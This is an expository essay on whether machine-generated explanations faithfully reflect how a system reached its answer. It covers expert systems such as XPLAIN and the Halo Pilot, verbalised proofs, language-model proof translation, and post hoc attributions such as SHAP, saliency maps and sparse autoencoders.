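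Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was to have a computer write the advisor and keep a record of its reasons. It drew on two stores of knowledge. The first held medical facts about causes. For example, high calcium and low potassium both make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect. The second store held general methods, such as this one:

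- Goal: anticipate drug toxicity.
- Rationale: find any condition that causes a dangerous change which too much of the drug also causes.
- Method: if the patient has that condition, reduce the dose; otherwise maintain it.

XPLAIN started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals, including "anticipate toxicity". It compared the rationale above with the medical facts, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a piece of code for each. It also stored the tree of goals, with the method and facts behind each piece of code. Using this record, it could answer a doctor who typed "why?" when the advisor asked about potassium. It explained that low potassium and digitalis both push the heart towards fibrillation, so the system reduces the dose when potassium is low. XPLAIN's methods also marked record-keeping steps so that it could leave them out of explanations for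 doctors.

XPLAIN's answer included causal facts that the finished advisor did not consult when it ran. As an account of one consultation, it was like a printout of MYCIN's tetracycline rule with the facts about children's teeth added. But XPLAIN had used the causal facts to write the rule, and its answer came from a record made as it did so. The answer was therefore a faithful account of why the rule was in the program.

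Stating the reasons also exposed a mistake in the old advisor, which treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports that myxedema did not meet the new method's requirement that the effects of such conditions be additive. A second look at the medical literature showed that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. The old trace had described the code correctly, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

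Few developers took up this approach. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, discuss a later framework by Swartout and others that also built an expert system's rules from more abstract knowledge. They suggest that developers found it a burden to write down knowledge that the system didn't need for its reasoning.

### A second argument for the same answer

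Wick and Thompson (1989) argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise an expert system's reasoning substantially and add further knowledge, which makes explaining a problem in its own right. Their "reconstructive" approach leaves the expert system unchanged. After the system reaches its answer, a separate program uses its own knowledge of the subject to look for a causal chain from the original data to that answer.

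Suppose an expert system concludes that a car has a flat battery by ruling out nineteen other faults. The explainer might leave out the nineteen tests and point out that the lights are dim and the engine turns over slowly, both signs of a flat battery. Most drivers would find that much more helpful.

In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) defends the method by comparing it with how human experts explain their solutions. Experts remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. The method would also let engineers choose the best problem-solving strategy without worrying about whether users could follow it. Constructing the explanation might even improve the system, since trying to justify a rule that the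 system learned from experience could reveal exceptions to it.

The comparison with human experts also supports the obvious objection that this is rationalisation. An expert who fills a gap in memory from a textbook reports a good reason for the conclusion, which may not be the reason they reached it. Moore and Paris (1991) put fidelity first among their requirements in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. They hold that software must build its explanations directly from the knowledge it used to solve the problem. This excludes a separate explainer with its own knowledge, and it excludes prewritten text because nobody can guarantee that the text will still match the program after the program changes.

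Their condition is sensible but not strong enough alone. Both proofs that Ada may enter the lab come from the same knowledge base, so an explainer could meet the condition and still print the proof the engine did not use. The explainer would also need a record of the run, which Moore and Paris include among the sources an explainer should have.

A reconstruction can hide a fault in the program. Suppose a bug makes the car program answer "flat battery" for every red car. When a red car comes in with dim lights and a slow engine, the program gives that answer, the explainer finds the causal chain, and the mechanic sees an excellent argument for a correct diagnosis. The mechanic can't tell from the argument that the program will give the same answer for the next red car, whatever is wrong with it. The program is like Lehrer's lawyer, who had a sound argument for his client's innocence but believed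 in that innocence because of the cards.

A program can honestly give the user a different argument from the one it used, as long as it says so. Suppose it prints "The battery is flat, because the lights are dim and the engine turns slowly." This is a claim about the car, and a mechanic can check it. But a user who has just typed "why?" will probably read it as an account of how the system reached its conclusion, which in this case it is not, so the printout should state that the argument is a separate one. The labelled argument is a legitimate answer for a driver deciding whether to buy a battery, but the wrong one for an engineer investigating a run of bad diagnoses.

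A faithful explainer must also be capable of finding no explanation. If it can find a plausible chain of reasoning for any conclusion, finding one is no evidence that the conclusion is right. The developers could measure this by giving it wrong diagnoses and counting how many it justifies.

Swartout considered a related departure from the truth, which he called telling white lies. An earlier version of the digitalis advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold. A later version cut the dose more the lower the potassium was. Swartout proposed that XPLAIN could explain the old rule first, because it is easier to grasp, and then describe how the new one differs. Teachers often do this, and it is fair as long as the correction follows. If the explanation stopped at the old rule, a doctor whose patient's potassium was just below the threshold would expect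 the full cut and be puzzled by a tiny one.

Barzilay and colleagues found a way to write explanations for the reader without a second round of reasoning. An engineer designs a simplified model of the subject for explanations, and the expert system fills it in while it reasons. This ties the explanation to what the system did in that run, but the simplification can remove something important. Their example is a program that recommends security measures. Its reasoning engine uses a "prevents" relation that links a defence and its location to a type of damage, the places where the defence prevents it, and any other damage that would negate the defence. The simplified model links only the defence and the damage, so a reader learns which damage the defence prevents but not what would negate it.

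### Three systems take a chemistry exam

The Halo Pilot, a six-month project in the early 2000s, showed expert readers different kinds of explanation. Vulcan, a company owned by Paul Allen, paid for it as a first step towards a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could teach science and assist researchers. Three teams took part. SRI International worked with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, while Ontoprise and Cycorp each entered their own system.

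The teams had four months to encode 70 pages of a college chemistry textbook. Vulcan then locked the systems away and released an exam of 100 new questions, modelled on the Advanced Placement tests that American students take for college credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their formal languages, and a panel checked that the translations neither added nor omitted information. Half the questions were multiple choice, and many of the others had several parts, for a total of 168 gradable parts.

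Three chemistry professors marked every part independently, giving up to one mark for the answer and up to one for the explanation. Barker, Chaudhri and colleagues (2004), in *A Question-Answering System for AP Chemistry*, the SRI team's account, report the average scores:

| Team | How its system produced explanations | Answers | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | Engineers chose which facts to explain and wrote the wording | 49% | 36% |
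| Ontoprise | A second round of inference turned the recorded proof into text, mostly with hand-written templates | 44% | 32% |
| Cycorp | Cyc filtered the proof and generated the English automatically | 37% | 24% |

SRI's 49% for answers corresponded roughly to a 3 on the test's five-point scale, which is enough for credit at some good universities.

#### The template for ion concentration

SRI's engine recorded the rules it used to derive each fact. The team had learned from earlier expert systems that users could not follow such records, so an engineer spent about three months attaching explanation templates to the rules. One rule calculates the concentration of ions in a solution. If the dissolved substance is a strong electrolyte, meaning that it splits almost completely into ions, the rule sets the concentration to its maximum. The template for that case has three parts:

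| Part | What the engineer wrote | What the program printed for sodium hydroxide |
|---|---|---|
| Entry text | A sentence giving the general rule: for a strong electrolyte, the ions reach their highest possible concentration | The same sentence |
| Supporting facts | The substance's electrolyte status | Sodium hydroxide is a strong base, and strong bases are strong electrolytes |
| Exit text | "The concentration of ions in", then the substance, "is", then the value | The concentration is 1.00 molar |

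The result is short and reads like a textbook. The supporting fact has its own template, which the program prints between the entry and exit texts, so the explanation can go as deep as the engineer wants. But the text omits the source of the 1.00 figure.

The engineer wrote the template for each explanation, and the program filled in only the substance and the value. Barker and colleagues acknowledge that the facts an explanation cites "need not even be the same" as those the engine used in its derivation. The software had no way to ensure that the text was faithful to the formal rule, so the engineer had to do it. If someone later corrected the rule so that it also checked how much of the substance had dissolved, the program would keep printing the old sentence until someone edited the template too.

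Even a well-written SRI explanation could leave the order of the reasoning unclear. One question asked what sodium azide, the chemical in car air bags, breaks down into. The printed answer first classifies the reaction by comparing sodium's state before the reaction with its state in the product. It identifies the products, sodium and nitrogen, only later, so a reader cannot tell where the information about the product in the first step came from.

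#### Sixteen pages of correct chemistry

Cycorp's explanations stayed closest to the proof. Cyc could already put any step into English, however minor. Its engineers therefore spent much of their effort deciding what to filter out, but they did not filter enough. Some explanations ran to more than 16 pages, and calculations appeared one arithmetic step at a time. The professors rarely found anything incorrect, but complained that the important chemistry was "buried". One grader said that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

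The explanations that followed the proof most closely scored worst, and the ones with the most human editing scored best. These scores are weaker evidence than they look that the professors preferred a good story to an accurate record.

One reason is that explanation marks partly depended on answer marks. Barker and colleagues note that the professors rarely gave marks to a good explanation of a wrong answer. A system with fewer right answers therefore had fewer chances to earn explanation marks. SRI and Ontoprise each earned about 73 explanation marks for every 100 answer marks, and Cycorp earned about 65. If Cycorp had matched SRI's rate, its explanation score would have been 27% instead of 24%, closing only three points of the 12-point gap. Most of the gap was therefore associated with Cycorp's lower answer score.

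Some of those answers were lost for reasons that had little to do with chemistry. On multiple-choice questions, Cyc first tried to prove one of the five options. If that failed, it tried to show which options were wrong, and it sometimes returned more than one letter. The professors gave no credit for these answers, although reporting that two options remained would have accurately described how far the system had got.

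According to *Intelligent, Knowledgeable Systems*, by UT-Austin's Knowledge Systems Group, an explanation had to be succinct as well as correct, coherent and logical to earn full marks, so a professor who marked down a 16-page proof was following the marking rules. The professors did not coordinate their standards and some were stricter than others, but they ranked the systems in the same order.

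The pilot still gives good evidence that experts find a long, unedited proof tiresome even when every line is correct. They also wanted one general statement in place of several near-identical passages. These preferences are compatible with faithfulness, since a program can shorten a proof and merge repeated steps without inventing anything.

Barker and colleagues report that some of their explanations were too shallow. For example, when the program looked up an equilibrium constant, a number that describes how far a reaction goes, it reported the stored value. The graders wanted to see how one might derive the value, but the program had not derived it, so the shallow explanation was the faithful one. A reconstructive explainer could have supplied the derivation and would probably have earned a better mark for an argument that the program never used.

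The professors could not have graded faithfulness, because they saw only the printed answers and explanations. A program that looked up each answer in a table and printed a paragraph written by a good teacher would have scored close to full marks for both. Cycorp's low marks and SRI's high marks are therefore not evidence of whether their explanations were faithful.

The pilot also cannot separate the effect of staying close to the proof from the effects of other differences between the systems. For instance, Cyc's automatically generated English was clumsy, which might have lowered its marks at any length. A fairer experiment would use one engine and one set of correct answers, and give different professors either the full proof, a short version of it, or an equally short text that argues for the answer in another way. If the two short texts scored the same, the professors would be rewarding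 brevity and could not tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one.

SRI's engine kept a record of the rules behind every fact it derived. An engineer with access to the system could therefore check directly whether each printed explanation was faithful, by comparing the facts it cites with those in the record.

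## Turning machine proofs into ordinary language

In the Halo Pilot, SRI's program only filled gaps in sentences an engineer had written. A program that explains proofs nobody has seen before must compose the text itself, deciding which steps to mention, how to group and order them, which words to use, and how to connect the sentences. Any of these choices can mislead a reader about the proof.

### How PROVERB writes a proof

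PROVERB, a program from the 1990s, turns the output of an automatic theorem prover into paragraphs like those in a mathematics textbook. *Translating Machine-Generated Resolution Proofs into ND-Proofs at the Assertion Level* reports that even experienced mathematicians find most machine-made proofs hard to follow. The usual remedy is to convert them into natural deduction, a style closer to everyday argument, but this produces proofs by contradiction nested inside one another. PROVERB therefore first builds a new proof in which most steps apply a definition or a theorem. *Reconstructing proofs at the assertion level* describes how these steps combine smaller ones. For example, if a is in U and U is a subset of F, PROVERB's proof takes one step to show that a is in F. A strictly logical proof would expand the definition of "subset" into a statement about every element, substitute a into it,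 and apply the result.

The program then has to put a branching proof into a single line of text. Huang's *Planning Argumentative Texts* describes twelve schemas for common patterns. For a proof by cases, the program first shows that one of the cases must hold, then announces and proves each in turn. Where two branches are independent, it can present the shorter one first, so that the reader doesn't have to keep the unfinished branch in mind for long. When no schema applies, it picks the next step most closely related to the objects it has just mentioned.

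A later component marks each reason as "explicit" or "omit". In Huang's example, it keeps the reason that a is in U and omits the reason that U is a subset of F, so the program prints "Since a is an element of U, a is an element of F." *Proof Verbalization as an Application of NLG* (Huang and Fiedler, 1997) adds that this component also paraphrases and combines statements before a final component produces grammatical sentences.

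Huang gives a complete example, a proof that a group and its subgroup have the same unit element. (A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and its unit element is the one that changes nothing, like 0.) The proof takes an element u of the subgroup and shows that both unit elements solve the equation u∗X = u. In a group that equation has only one solution, so the two are the same. One sentence says that u is in the group because it is in the subgroup, but omits that the subgroup is part of the group. The omission is harmless here because that fact appears two sentences earlier.

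The paragraph is a good account of the proof PROVERB built, but a much weaker account of the prover's work. The prover combined clauses until it reached a contradiction and never applied "the definition of subset" as one step.

Coscoy, Kahn and Théry (1995), in *Extracting text from proofs*, stayed closer to the machine's own proof. They generated text from the proof terms of Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant. A proof term is the fully detailed proof that Coq's kernel checks. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so a program can write "assume A" where the function begins and "therefore B" where it ends. The text then describes exactly what the kernel accepted, but it does not show how anybody found the proof. According to *Coqatoo* (2017), the two programs that offered this feature stopped being maintained, the second after 2003. *Coqatoo*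 revived the idea but generates its text from the higher-level commands that a person writes.

### Why the parent is smiling

Lenat and Marcus illustrate machine deduction with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? The engine has a description of the situation and six rules, which, slightly reworded, are:

- A1: People love their children.
- A2: People are happy to learn of a significant accomplishment by someone they love.
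- A3: People smile when something has made them happy.
- A4: A person's first step counts as a significant accomplishment.
- A5: If you see an event, you know who did what.
- A6: A person's daughter is one of their children.

The engine works by refutation, so it adds the assumption that the parent is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. Lenat and Marcus give the first two conclusions and leave the rest to the reader. One way to finish the proof is:

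1. People love their daughters (A6 and A1).
2. The parent loves this daughter (line 1 and the situation).
3. The parent knows that the daughter is walking (A5 and the situation).
4. The daughter has accomplished something significant (A4, and the fact that she has never walked before).
5. The parent is happy (A2 and lines 2, 3 and 4).
6. The parent is smiling (A3 and line 5).
7. This contradicts the assumption.

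The English answer to "why?" is a direct argument. It begins by explaining that you love your daughters because they are your children and you love your children. It omits the assumption that the parent is not smiling. This makes little difference for the proof above, because the first six lines never use the assumption and already form a direct argument.

But a refutation can also start from the assumption that the parent is not smiling. Then by A3 nothing has made the parent happy, and by A2 the parent has not learned of any significant accomplishment by someone they love. A direct retelling of this proof cites the right rules but reverses the steps. An auditor can rely on the retelling to learn which rules the engine used, but a programmer can't rely on it to trace a fault in the engine.

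The direct retelling also leaves out that the engine rejects the assumption only because it treats every rule as having no exceptions while it builds the proof. Lenat and Marcus reason that the situation and the rules are given as true, so the assumption must be false. Yet they describe the same rules as only "true by default". If the rules have exceptions, the contradiction shows only that at least one of eight statements fails in this case, and it could be a rule. For example, this parent might be too anxious about a fall to smile.

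#### A rule of thumb and a universal statement

In logic, A1 is

∀x ∀y ((Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y)) → Loves(x, y))

This formula means that every person loves every child they have, so one unloving parent makes it false. The English sentence "People love their children" allows exceptions, which makes it truer of families and closer to the intended meaning, but the engine used the formula. "Every parent loves every one of their children" would be a more faithful translation, and it would also show readers that the rule is too strong.

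If each of the six rules holds in 95% of cases and their exceptions are independent, all six hold together in about 74% of cases (0.95⁶). The chance that the parent is smiling could be higher, since people smile for other reasons and a rule like A6 has hardly any exceptions. Still, Lenat and Marcus call the conclusion "extremely likely", which requires more reliable rules. If each rule held in 99% of cases, all six would hold together in about 94%.

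An argument that relies on rules of thumb becomes less reliable as it gets longer. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If such an argument used a hundred independent rules that each held 99% of the time, they would all hold in only about 37% of cases. Lenat and Marcus warn that long chains of statements that are only usually true can lead to error. But Cyc generates its English from templates and uses further rules to join the steps into a paragraph, and a paragraph of plausible sentences doesn't look less reliable as it gets longer. Adding "usually" to each sentence would not help much, because few readers would work out the combined uncertainty. It would be more useful to end the paragraph with the number of rules of thumb in the argument.

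### Five distortions

The table gives an example of each of the main ways in which a correct proof can become misleading prose.

| Distortion | The proof | The English | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted step | a is in U, and U is a subset of F, so a is in F | "Since a is in U, a is in F" | Being in U is enough by itself |
| Lost quantifier scope | For every visitor, there is a guard who checks that visitor | "A guard checks every visitor" | One guard sees everybody |
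| Default stated as fact | By default, parents love their children | "The parent loves the daughter" | Somebody has evidence about this parent |
| "Because" implying a cause | People who are smiling are happy, and the parent is smiling | "The parent is happy because the parent is smiling" | Smiling made the parent happy |
| Suggestive predicate name | Loves(p, d), a symbol that occurs in two rules | "The parent loves the daughter" | The system knows what love involves |

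"Because" can introduce either a cause or a reason for believing something. This ambiguity is harmless in PROVERB's texts, since group theory doesn't involve causes. It is more likely to mislead in medicine and fault-finding, where programs often infer causes from their effects. "The battery is flat because the lights are dim" summarizes such an inference fairly but reverses cause and effect. "The lights are dim, so the battery is probably flat" avoids the problem.

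Quantifiers can also mislead readers when their scope is right. In the OWL knowledge base that implied that no people exist, "every violence level it has is high" was misleading because it is also true of anything with no violence level. A program that puts OWL inferences into ordinary language could prevent the misreading by adding "or it has none".

Predicate names are harder to deal with. The engine treats "loves" as a symbol that connects A1 to A2, and it would derive the same contradiction if "R17" replaced "loves" in both rules. A reader would have to ask what "the parent has relation R17 to the daughter" means, but understands "the parent loves the daughter" from experience. That reader might expect the system to conclude that the parent would be upset if the daughter fell, but the six rules don't imply it.

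### Language models as translators

Language models can now write prose that is far more readable than Cyc's. Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, measured the accuracy of such translations by having GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, translate 38 Lean proofs into English one step at a time. In one condition, a program selected a fixed template for each kind of step, such as "By using [theorems], [goal before] becomes [goal after]", and the model filled in the slots. In another, the prompt included worked examples but left the wording to the model. One author graded all 1,242 steps by hand.

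| Grade | Templates | Free wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.05% | 53.95% |
| False content | 5.15% | 2.50% |
| Too little information | 1.50% | 18.80% |
| Unnecessary or unsuitable content | 3.87% | 24.40% |
| Formal code left in the text | 0.40% | 0.40% |

Templates produced far more correct steps, but also twice as many false ones. Hattrori and colleagues explain that the free wording mentioned fewer specific variables and theorems, so there was less to get wrong. Which is better depends on the reader. Somebody learning the proof needs the details, but an auditor may prefer a vague sentence to a precise but false one, because the vague one prompts them to check the formal line. If errors were independent, a 20-step proof would contain no false content about 35% of the time with templates and 60% with free wording. Newer and larger models would probably do better than both.

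The model still had to choose what went into the templates' slots, so the templates alone did not cause the false content. When the model also received plain-English descriptions of the theorems each step used, the share of false steps fell from 8.05% to the 5.15% in the table.

A list of translated steps is not a readable proof, so the model also had to summarise them. Hattrori and colleagues compared summarising everything in one pass with summarising each sub-proof first and then combining the results. They scored 17 summaries on whether they captured the key points of the textbook proofs. The two methods scored almost the same, at 0.833 for one pass and 0.857 for the staged version. But four of the one-pass summaries added reasoning that was not in the proof or contained serious inconsistencies, while none of the staged ones had significant faults of that kind. One one-pass summary, of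 a proof about the greatest lower bound of the positive numbers, relies near its end on a "prior conclusion" that it never reached. Such faults barely affect the score because it counts key points and does not penalise invented reasoning.

*AIProver* (2026) argues that translating formal proofs into prose is much more reliable than the reverse, because a formal statement already contains every hypothesis and quantifier. It argues that the errors are mostly omissions and changes in meaning, which can be found by comparing the two texts. *AIProver* therefore uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write the prose and a different model, CriticLeanGPT, to check it, so that the checker does not overlook the same errors as the writer. This is better than having a model check its own work, though two models trained on much the same text could still overlook some of the same errors.

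Fixed templates with no model to fill the slots are easier to audit. A person can compare each one with the rule it describes, and a badly worded template goes wrong in the same way every time, so a single correction can fix it everywhere. However, Hattrori and colleagues found it extremely time-consuming to identify everything a Lean command can do and to write suitable templates and examples. A language model can handle a command nobody anticipated, but checking one paragraph of its output does not show that the next will be right.

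### Translating the English back into logic

The English can be checked automatically if a model translates it back into a formula and a prover tests whether that formula is equivalent to the original. This is much stricter than comparing words. Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, give the example of changing "is raining today" to "is not raining today" in a sentence. The altered sentence still scores 0.74 out of 1 on BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap.

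Karia and colleagues generated random formulas and had 17 models translate them into English, then back into formulas with no memory of the original. For formulas with more than 20 logical operators, no model preserved the meaning even half the time. The models were from 2024, and random formulas are more complicated than most rules people write.

A failed round trip does not show which translation went wrong. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had AI models translate 227 rules of Texas traffic and wildlife law from English into logic, back into English, and into logic again. On the first attempt, the two formulas matched for between 45% and 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged where each of its own failures began. It chose the step from logic into English least often,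 in 21% of diagnoses for traffic law and 8% for wildlife law. That fits *AIProver*'s argument, but a human annotator agreed with Claude's diagnosis in only seven of eleven cases.

When the error was in the English, a typical cause was that the model had restated an exception to a duty as a positive rule. The next translation then encoded the opposite of the original meaning. This is worrying for any system that relies on default rules.

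The check also raises false alarms. The annotator found that eight of eleven formulas that failed it were faithful to the law. In *ITPEval* (2026), a similar test on theorem statements, success depended heavily on the formal language. About a third of the models' outputs passed a basic check in Rocq and in HOL Light, another proof assistant, compared with around 11% in Lean and 4.3% at the final step in Isabelle. A failure in Isabelle may therefore show only that the model writes Isabelle badly. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that round trips do not always reliably show whether a translation is correct.

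Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may interpret the English differently from a person. Suppose a program renders A1 as "People love their children". A model translating that back into first-order logic would very likely produce the universal formula again, so the prover would report a match, but a reader would still take the sentence as a rule of thumb. The ambiguous "A guard checks every visitor" could also pass if the model happened to produce the intended reading. Suggestive predicate names go undetected too, since Amrollahi and colleagues found that the English tended to repeat them word for word. The test compares single statements, so it cannot catch a misleading "because" between two of them. Translation back is better at catching omissions than the other four distortions, provided that the text covers every step and the second translator does not guess what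 is missing.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether a formal statement matches what somebody asked for. One model describes the formal statement in English without seeing the request, and a second compares that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the formal statement removed the last. The first model correctly described the result as everything except the last item, and the second detected the mismatch.

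Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't succeed just by spotting edits. The score averaged the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. The tool scored 87.9% to 93.1%, compared with 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model that saw both texts at once. But with the strongest judge they tried, the tool's advantage over a well-briefed single model almost vanished. In an earlier study by other researchers, a similar tool did worse than a direct comparison.

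Their most useful result for proof explanations was that the share of bad pairs the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when the first model could see the request. A writer who knows what a formal statement is supposed to mean tends to describe that meaning, even when the statement is wrong.

Withholding the request would not be enough in the smiling parent example, because every language model can already explain why parents smile. A developer could test for this by deleting A6, the step that connects daughters with children, and having the model put the rest of the proof into ordinary language. An accurate version would leave a gap or point it out. If the model still writes that parents love their daughters because daughters are children, that sentence came from its training, not the proof.

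## Post hoc explanations of neural networks

A reader who doubts a translated proof can check it against the formal proof, but a neural network's answer comes with no formal proof to check. The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers, and none of the weights is a statement such as "professors are staff". Researchers therefore often rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure builds after the network has given its answer.

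A common kind of post hoc explanation is feature attribution, which scores each feature, or part of the input, by its importance to the output. The features of a loan application might be income and past debts, and those of an image are its pixels. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) lists recent uses of such methods in neuroscience, physics, economics and medicine.

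### Sharing out the credit for letting Ada in

Suppose the university replaces the door's engine with a small neural network that ignores suspensions and has two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 for professors, and the second, x₂, is 1 for fire wardens. The network outputs 1, which opens the door, if either input is 1. Both of Ada's inputs are 1.

The best-known attribution tool, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. For Ada the calculation runs as follows:

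1. Average the output over all four possible inputs. Three of them open the door, so the average is 3/4.
2. Fix x₁ at Ada's value. The output is now always 1, so x₁ has added 1/4.
3. Fix x₂ as well. The output is still 1, so x₂ has added nothing.
4. Repeat in the other order. Now x₂ adds 1/4 and x₁ adds nothing.
5. Average the two orders. Each feature gets 1/8.

The scores add up to 1/4, the gap between Ada's output and the average. For n features, the score of feature i is

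φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the average output when the features in S have Ada's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The scores depend on the population used for the averages. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background population. If only one visitor in ten were a professor and, independently, one in ten were a fire warden, the average output would be 0.19 and each of Ada's features would get 0.405, even though the network would be unchanged.

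A score of 1/8 also doesn't mean that the output would fall by 1/8 if Ada retired. Running the network with x₁ set to 0 shows that it would stay at 1. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They found that running the model repeatedly can work better, once the user has decided exactly what they want to know.

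#### Two networks with the same scores

The door's network could be either of these:

- Network A: max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- Network B: max(0, x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Each network has two hidden units, one for each "max", and both networks give the right output for every visitor. When Ada arrives, the first unit of network A outputs 1 because she is a professor, and the second outputs 0. In network B, the 1 comes from her being a fire warden. The networks differ in much the same way as the door's backward and forward engines.

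SHAP gives both features 1/8 for either network because its calculation uses only the outputs. Its values measure how the output varies with the input, so we can't tell from them which network controls the door, or even whether the explainer examined the right model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a company could connect the explainer to a harmless stand-in for a biased model, and the explanation would then be faithful to the stand-in.

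SHAP ignores how a network calculates its outputs, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) treats this as a virtue. It requires "implementation invariance", meaning that two networks with identical outputs for all inputs must get identical attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) breaks this rule. LRP passes credit backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. For Ada, it gives all the credit to her professorship in network A and all of it to her role as fire warden in network B. An auditor who wants to know what the network used should count that in LRP's favour. Implementation invariance repeats the assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg criticised, that systems with the same answers must reason in the same way.

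### Scrambling the weights

Looking inside the network does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency map at each stage. The map should change if it depends on what the network has learned.

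Maps based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output, changed when the team scrambled the network's layers. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when the whole network was random. Two other methods, including integrated gradients, fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the team had scrambled many layers, but the pattern of which pixels counted for or against the answer became unrelated to the original almost immediately.

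In a second test, the team trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to anyone who didn't know the labels had been shuffled. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a neural network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the results depend on the task. When an image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. So a method that fails the original test may still be useful on other tasks. Passing the test also proves little, because a program that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would pass if its picture changed whenever the weights did.

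The problem persists. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that maps from a new method, SplitLRP, barely changed on two of three similarity measures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) suggests comparing the routes credit takes back through the network instead of the finished maps. This comparison can distinguish a trained network from a randomised one even when their maps look alike.

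### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, so nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against explanations that imitate a whole model with a simpler one, but it is weaker against explanations of single decisions. Ada's five-line trace, for example, is far smaller than the door's engine and still accurately reports the steps it lists.

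Rudin gives a more persuasive example, a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Such a model might use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An imitation that used race instead could make nearly the same predictions. Anyone who relied on it to explain the model would then tell a defendant that the model predicted an arrest because of their race, which the model never used. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

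Rudin proposes using models that people can read instead. One such model, with three rules about age and past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS. Its rules accurately describe its computation because the computer runs those rules. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as age and past crimes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models. It accepts that post hoc methods can succeed but argues that nothing guarantees that they will, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions and doesn't tie them to anything readable.

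### Newer methods in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to explain the activity inside a network. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that people can name each one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their output accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. On real networks, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the network's behaviour.

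*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 such features with what happened when the experimenters altered each feature directly. In the linear version of the test, the scores gave some indication of how much a feature mattered (correlation 0.26) but not of the direction of its effect (−0.05, indistinguishable from zero).

Another new method uses one language model to describe a network's internal state in words and a second to rebuild the state from the description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions contain false claims about the text the network was reading, and further training does not make these less frequent. Checking a description by rebuilding the state has the same weakness as translating English back into logic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)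 points out that a description can identify a state well enough for the second model to rebuild it while being wrong about what the state does. A better test is to alter the state and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

Researchers also disagree about how to score faithfulness. Sufficiency measures whether the output holds when only the features cited in an explanation are kept, while comprehensiveness measures whether it falls when those features are removed. An explanation of Ada's entry that cites only her professorship gets the best possible score for sufficiency but the worst possible score for comprehensiveness, because she would still be let in as a fire warden.

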